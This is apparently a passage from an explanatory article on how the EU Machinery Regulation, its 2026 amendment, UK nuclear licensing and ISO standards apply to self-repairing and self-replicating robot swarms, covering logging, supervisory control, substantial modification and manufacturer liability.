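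Protection against tampering preserves a robot's records, including any that are wrong. A robot with a dirty sensor will store wrong readings, so investigators would also need its neighbours' records of the same moments to begin an inquiry. Operators may be legally required to keep all of these records.

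## What the law asks of machines that change themselves

Logs, tests after repair and lists of permitted repairs are voluntary unless a law requires them. For robots sold or used in the EU, the main law is the Machinery Regulation, *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (consolidated text, 2026). It applies from 20 January 2027 and replaces a 2006 directive. Machines that lawfully reached the market before that date can stay on sale.

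The Regulation places the main duties on the manufacturer. Before a new machine reaches the market or starts work, the manufacturer must assess its risks, design it to meet essential health and safety requirements, write technical documentation, sign a declaration of conformity and attach the CE mark. This procedure works best when a person finishes building the machine before it starts work, but self-repair and self-replication change that order.

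### Which swarms the Regulation covers

Most research swarms fall outside the Regulation, which exempts machines specially designed for research and temporary use in laboratories. It also excludes military and police machines, seagoing vessels, and aeronautical products to the extent that aviation law already covers the same requirements. The Regulation would normally cover a commercial swarm that moved goods in a warehouse.

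None of the Regulation's definitions mentions swarms. The closest one covers several machines that are "arranged and controlled so that they function as an integral whole", and treats them as one machine. A production line clearly fits this definition. It is arguable whether a swarm does, because its robots work towards a shared goal but nothing controls them as a whole. If a swarm does count as one machine, its manufacturer must assess the risks that arise from interaction between the robots, such as one stuck robot holding up the rest.

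Other rules don't depend on that answer. When machines are designed to work together, a stop control must also be able to stop related equipment whose continued operation may be dangerous. But the Regulation exempts the travelling function of mobile machines from its general section on stopping, so this duty would cover a robot's gripper or cutting tool but not its driving, which has separate rules.

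### The rules on self-evolving behaviour

The Regulation has special requirements for machines with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour or logic" that work with varying levels of autonomy. It does not define self-evolving. The requirements are as follows:

- The control system must not cause the machine to act beyond its defined task and movement space.
- Where software performs a safety function, the machine must be able to record data on its safety-related decisions, and the data must remain available for a year.
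- It must be possible "at all times" to correct the machine so that it stays inherently safe.

Heute's *Mähroboter*, an Austrian news article, illustrates the first rule with a robot lawnmower that learns as it works but is not allowed to decide to mow the pavement too. Robots in a self-repairing swarm could lawfully take modules from their neighbours only if their defined task included doing so.

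To follow the second rule, robots would have to unload their records regularly. At the logging rate estimated for the collision-checking drones, a year of continuous work would produce roughly 53 gigabytes, far more than the cloakroom robots could store. The law also allows these records to be used only to prove conformity when a national authority asks for them, so it does not give an injured worker a right to see them.

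The third rule is hardest to meet in places without radio contact, where swarms would be most useful, because nobody can correct a robot there. A permission that expires would eventually stop the robot, but it is unclear whether a half-hour delay satisfies "at all times".

Some requirements apply to every machine, whether or not it evolves. The manufacturer must set the limits of the safety functions in the risk assessment. Neither the machine nor its operators may change settings or rules if doing so could create a hazard. These requirements support the idea of a small monitor that repair software cannot alter. The machine must also keep a log of interventions and of each uploaded version of its safety software for five years after the upload.

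The Regulation requires autonomous mobile machines to have a supervisory function where relevant. This function lets a person receive information from the machine remotely and order it to stop, start or move to a safe position. The machine must not be able to operate when the function is inactive. Read strictly, this would rule out swarms that lose contact in mines and tunnels. However, the Regulation defines the function as "non permanent surveillance", which could allow gaps in contact.

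### When an outside body must assess the machine

Manufacturers assess most machines themselves. The Regulation requires an outside organisation, called a notified body, to assess systems with self-evolving behaviour that use machine learning to ensure a safety function. The body does not assess the rest of the machine. It may examine a sample design, approve the manufacturer's quality system or check a single unit.

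A safety function is one that reduces a risk and whose failure could increase it. Suppose a swarm learns from past faults to recognise worn motors, as O'Keeffe's systems do. If it uses this ability only to collect more items, an error reduces output, and the manufacturer can assess the system without outside review. If the same software decides when a robot is too worn to brake safely near people, it performs a safety function, and a notified body would probably have to examine it.

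A recital in the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230*, as published in 2023, excludes software from outside assessment if it cannot learn or evolve and only carries out programmed functions. Recitals are numbered explanations that guide interpretation but create no duties. A swarm that replaced its leader, swapped parts and copied itself entirely by fixed rules would therefore need no outside assessment on these grounds, whereas a single machine with a learning system that detected people would. The requirement depends on learning, although fixed rules can also produce group behaviour that nobody intended.

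### A robot takes a module from another robot

Suppose a warehouse robot drops a failed module and attaches one from another robot. Under the Regulation, this counts as a substantial modification only if it meets all of the following conditions:

1. The change, physical or digital, happens after the machine has reached the market or started work.
2. The manufacturer did not foresee or plan it.
3. It affects safety by creating a new hazard or increasing an existing risk.
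4. It makes certain protection necessary. This means either guards or protective devices that require a change to the safety control system, or extra measures to keep the machine stable or strong enough.

The result depends on which module the robot takes.

| Repair | Foreseen? | Greater risk? | Protection of the listed kind needed? | Substantial? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identical, sound module; swap described in the instructions | Yes | No | No | No |
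| Worn module that weakens the brakes; swap not foreseen | No | Yes | No, a lower speed is enough | No |
| Heavier module that makes the robot tip; swap not foreseen | No | Yes | Yes, ballast or a wider base | Yes |
| The same heavier module; manufacturer planned for it | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |

The repair in the second row makes the robot more dangerous but falls outside the definition, which leaves a gap. The related recital uses the broader phrase "new significant protective measures", but the article sets the legal test. In the last row, the manufacturer's original risk assessment must already cover the danger.

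The swap also changes the donor robot. If the donor has lost a module it needs for balance, the same test applies to it separately.

#### Who becomes the manufacturer

Whoever makes a substantial modification takes on the manufacturer's duties for the affected machine. They must reassess it and declare on their sole responsibility that it conforms. If the machine belongs to an assembly and the change affects only that machine, the rest of the assembly needs no new assessment. Someone who modifies their own machine for private use is exempt.

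The rule applies to "a natural or legal person", meaning a human being or an organisation such as a company. A robot is neither, so it cannot become the manufacturer of itself or a neighbouring robot. The text does not specify which person is responsible for a modification that a robot chose to make.

The original manufacturer is the strongest candidate for legal responsibility in most cases. If it designed the robot to make the repair, it foresaw the change and remains responsible. If the robot made a dangerous repair outside its design, the control system probably never met the requirements. The owner would be a stronger candidate if they had altered the repair software or left incompatible modules where the robots could pick them up. This argument rests on the wording of the law, and no court decision on a self-repairing robot supports it yet.

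The manufacturer must also design out fitting errors that could cause a risk or, failing that, put information on the parts to prevent them. A printed warning is of little use when a robot fits the parts. The Truss Link robots would be hard to defend under this rule because their magnets are unselective.

### A robot builds a copy

Under the Regulation, placing a machine on the market means supplying it for the first time in the course of a commercial activity. If a swarm's owner lets one robot assemble another from purchased modules and keeps the new robot for their own use, nobody has placed the new robot on the market, because the owner has not supplied it to anyone.

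A robot's copy of itself must still comply with the law. The definition of a manufacturer includes anyone who makes a machine and puts it into service for their own use, and a recital confirms that such a person has all the related duties. The robot's owner is therefore probably the copy's manufacturer, and must declare it safe before its first use. If the robot put the copy to work without that declaration, the owner would be in breach.

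Selling the copy or leasing it to another firm would place it on the market, and whoever marketed it under their own name would be its manufacturer. A company that kept ownership of its robots and sold only their work would be both manufacturer and user. The firm that supplied the modules has narrower duties. If its modules count as partly completed machinery, it must provide assembly instructions and a declaration of incorporation, and the person who builds the finished machine is responsible for the whole machine.

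The definition of a manufacturer fits the robot's owner better than the robot's maker, even though the owner may know least about the design. The maker arguably had the copies manufactured, but the definition also requires it to market them under its name, which it did not do. Whether the owner "manufactured" them is still debatable, because the owner may only have switched on a robot that was designed to multiply.

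Someone who substantially modifies their own machine for private use is exempt from a manufacturer's duties, but the definition of a manufacturer has no such exemption for someone who makes a machine for private use. A hobbyist would apparently take on these duties if their robot built a second robot, but not if it rebuilt itself.

The Regulation allows for series production, so an unchanged design would not need a new assessment for each copy. The manufacturer must have procedures that keep each unit in line with the design, and a robot that builds copies would need the most checking here. Every copy needs a year of construction and any serial number that identifies it. A robot that copied its parent's software exactly could also copy its serial number, which would make a faulty line of robots hard to recall. Each machine must meet the rules in force when it first reaches the market or enters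 service, so a robot sold in 2026 under the old rules could build a copy in 2028 that must meet the new ones.

None of these duties limits how many copies a swarm may make. The law applies to each machine separately, so a million compliant copies would be lawful under it. A cap would come only from the manufacturer's risk assessment or its definition of the robot's task.

### What lawyers and regulators still dispute

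The European Commission is preparing a guide to the Regulation, but it has not settled the questions above. In April 2026 the Machinery Regulation Editorial Group's *Status report following Editorial Group meeting on 09.04.2026* reported "slow progress" on substantial modification after two meetings and a wide variety of positions on safety functions that use AI. The consultancy IBF Solutions says in its November 2026 summary, *Guide to application of the Machinery Regulation (EU) 2023/1230*, that officials have approved four draft chapters, which cover tampering and control systems, seating, vibration, and overhead power lines. The chapters on AI safety functions and autonomous mobile machines are unfinished.

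The guide will not be legally binding, even once it is finished. At the *10th meeting of the Commission Expert Group on Machinery* (2026), the European Commission confirmed that the guide is only supportive, and member states pointed out that courts would follow the legal text.

Interpretations differ, for example, on whether the rule covers neural networks that engineers train and then freeze. The law firm Gowling WLG's *UK Machinery Legislation* (2026) says the Regulation requires a notified body for any machine that uses machine learning for safety functions. The words "self-evolving" suggest a narrower rule that excludes networks that no longer change. But the recital that justifies outside assessment also mentions opacity and dependence on data, and frozen networks have both.

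#### The amendment of July 2026

Until recently, the EU's AI Act was due to apply its rules for high-risk systems directly to AI safety components in machines. Under *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), the Commission must instead write equivalent requirements into the Machinery Regulation, and these must apply by 2 August 2028. They have to reflect the AI Act's provisions on matters such as quality management and monitoring after sale, which would suit machines that change in service. *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026), by the French occupational safety body EUROGIP, describes the aim as reorganising the duties without removing them, and confirms that the Machinery Regulation still applies from January 2027.

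Social Europe's *Simpler AI Rules Must Not Mean Weaker Safety for Europe’s Workers* argues that the change temporarily leaves machinery without an equivalent set of binding rules for AI. The gap is real, but part of it would exist even if the rules had not been moved, because the same amendment postponed the AI Act's requirements for AI built into products, including machines, until August 2028. The greater risk is that the Commission's replacement rules will arrive late or be weaker than the ones they replace.

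### Nuclear sites

The Regulation does not cover machines for nuclear installations if complying with it could undermine nuclear safety there. Britain is outside the EU and regulates its nuclear sites through the Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR). The ONR holds the company with the site licence responsible for everything done there, and expects it to show in a safety case that it has reduced risks as far as is reasonably practicable. The ONR does not approve types of robot for general sale.

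Every British nuclear site licence has the same 36 standard conditions, and several would restrict a self-repairing swarm whose work could affect safety. The company must control any modification to existing plant that may affect safety and classify it by its importance, and the Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) can require its own consent before the work goes ahead. This test is much wider than the EU's definition of a substantial modification, and it applies even to changes that the manufacturer foresaw. Robots would probably have to choose their repairs from a list that the company had assessed in advance.

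Another condition requires qualified and experienced people to carry out maintenance on plant that may affect safety, under the supervision of a similarly qualified person. The condition is worded for human maintenance workers. A company could argue that its engineers do the maintenance and the robots are their tools, but this is harder to defend when the engineers learn of a repair only afterwards.

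In 2024 the ONR and its American and Canadian counterparts advised developers to consider both how much autonomy an AI system has and how serious its failure would be. Under that approach, a swarm that photographed an empty store would face lighter demands than one that handled fuel, even if both used the same software. The company that holds the licence remains responsible whichever robot made the repair or built the copy, whereas EU law leaves that question open.

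### What robot safety standards cover

Standards turn general legal duties into testable figures and procedures. They are voluntary, but if the EU has published a standard's reference, a machine built to that standard is presumed to meet the legal requirements it covers.

| Standard | What it covers |
|---|---|
| ISO 12100 | Risk assessment and risk reduction for all machinery |
| ISO 10218 | Industrial robots and the workplaces built around them |
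| ISO 13482 | Service robots that work close to people |
| ISO 3691-4 | Driverless industrial trucks and their systems |

The last of these comes closest to covering a group of robots, because it applies to the system the trucks run in as well as to each truck. However, it was written for vehicles on prepared sites, not for robots that reorganise themselves through local messages. None of the four sets limits for emergent behaviour, and AERoS reports the same gap in robot standards generally.

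Work on standards for the new law is unlikely to fill this gap soon. According to the European Commission, experts had reviewed about 670 existing machinery standards by April 2026 to see whether they fit the Regulation. The priority for new work was a standard on protection against tampering, which would help a swarm resist forged commands. EUROGIP reported in August that no harmonised standard on AI was available yet under the Regulation. Until one is, manufacturers may rely on standards written for the AI Act.

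A dispute over the revision of ISO 12100 could also affect robots that exchange parts, because a robot whose joints must open to release a module has few places for a fixed guard. The draft would allow other solutions where fixed or interlocked guards are impractical, but France argued that the Regulation requires physical barriers.

Without a swarm standard, a manufacturer can still lawfully sell a swarm, but it must set its own limits on the group's behaviour and justify them in its technical documentation. If the robots do not learn, no outside body has to approve those limits before the swarm starts work.
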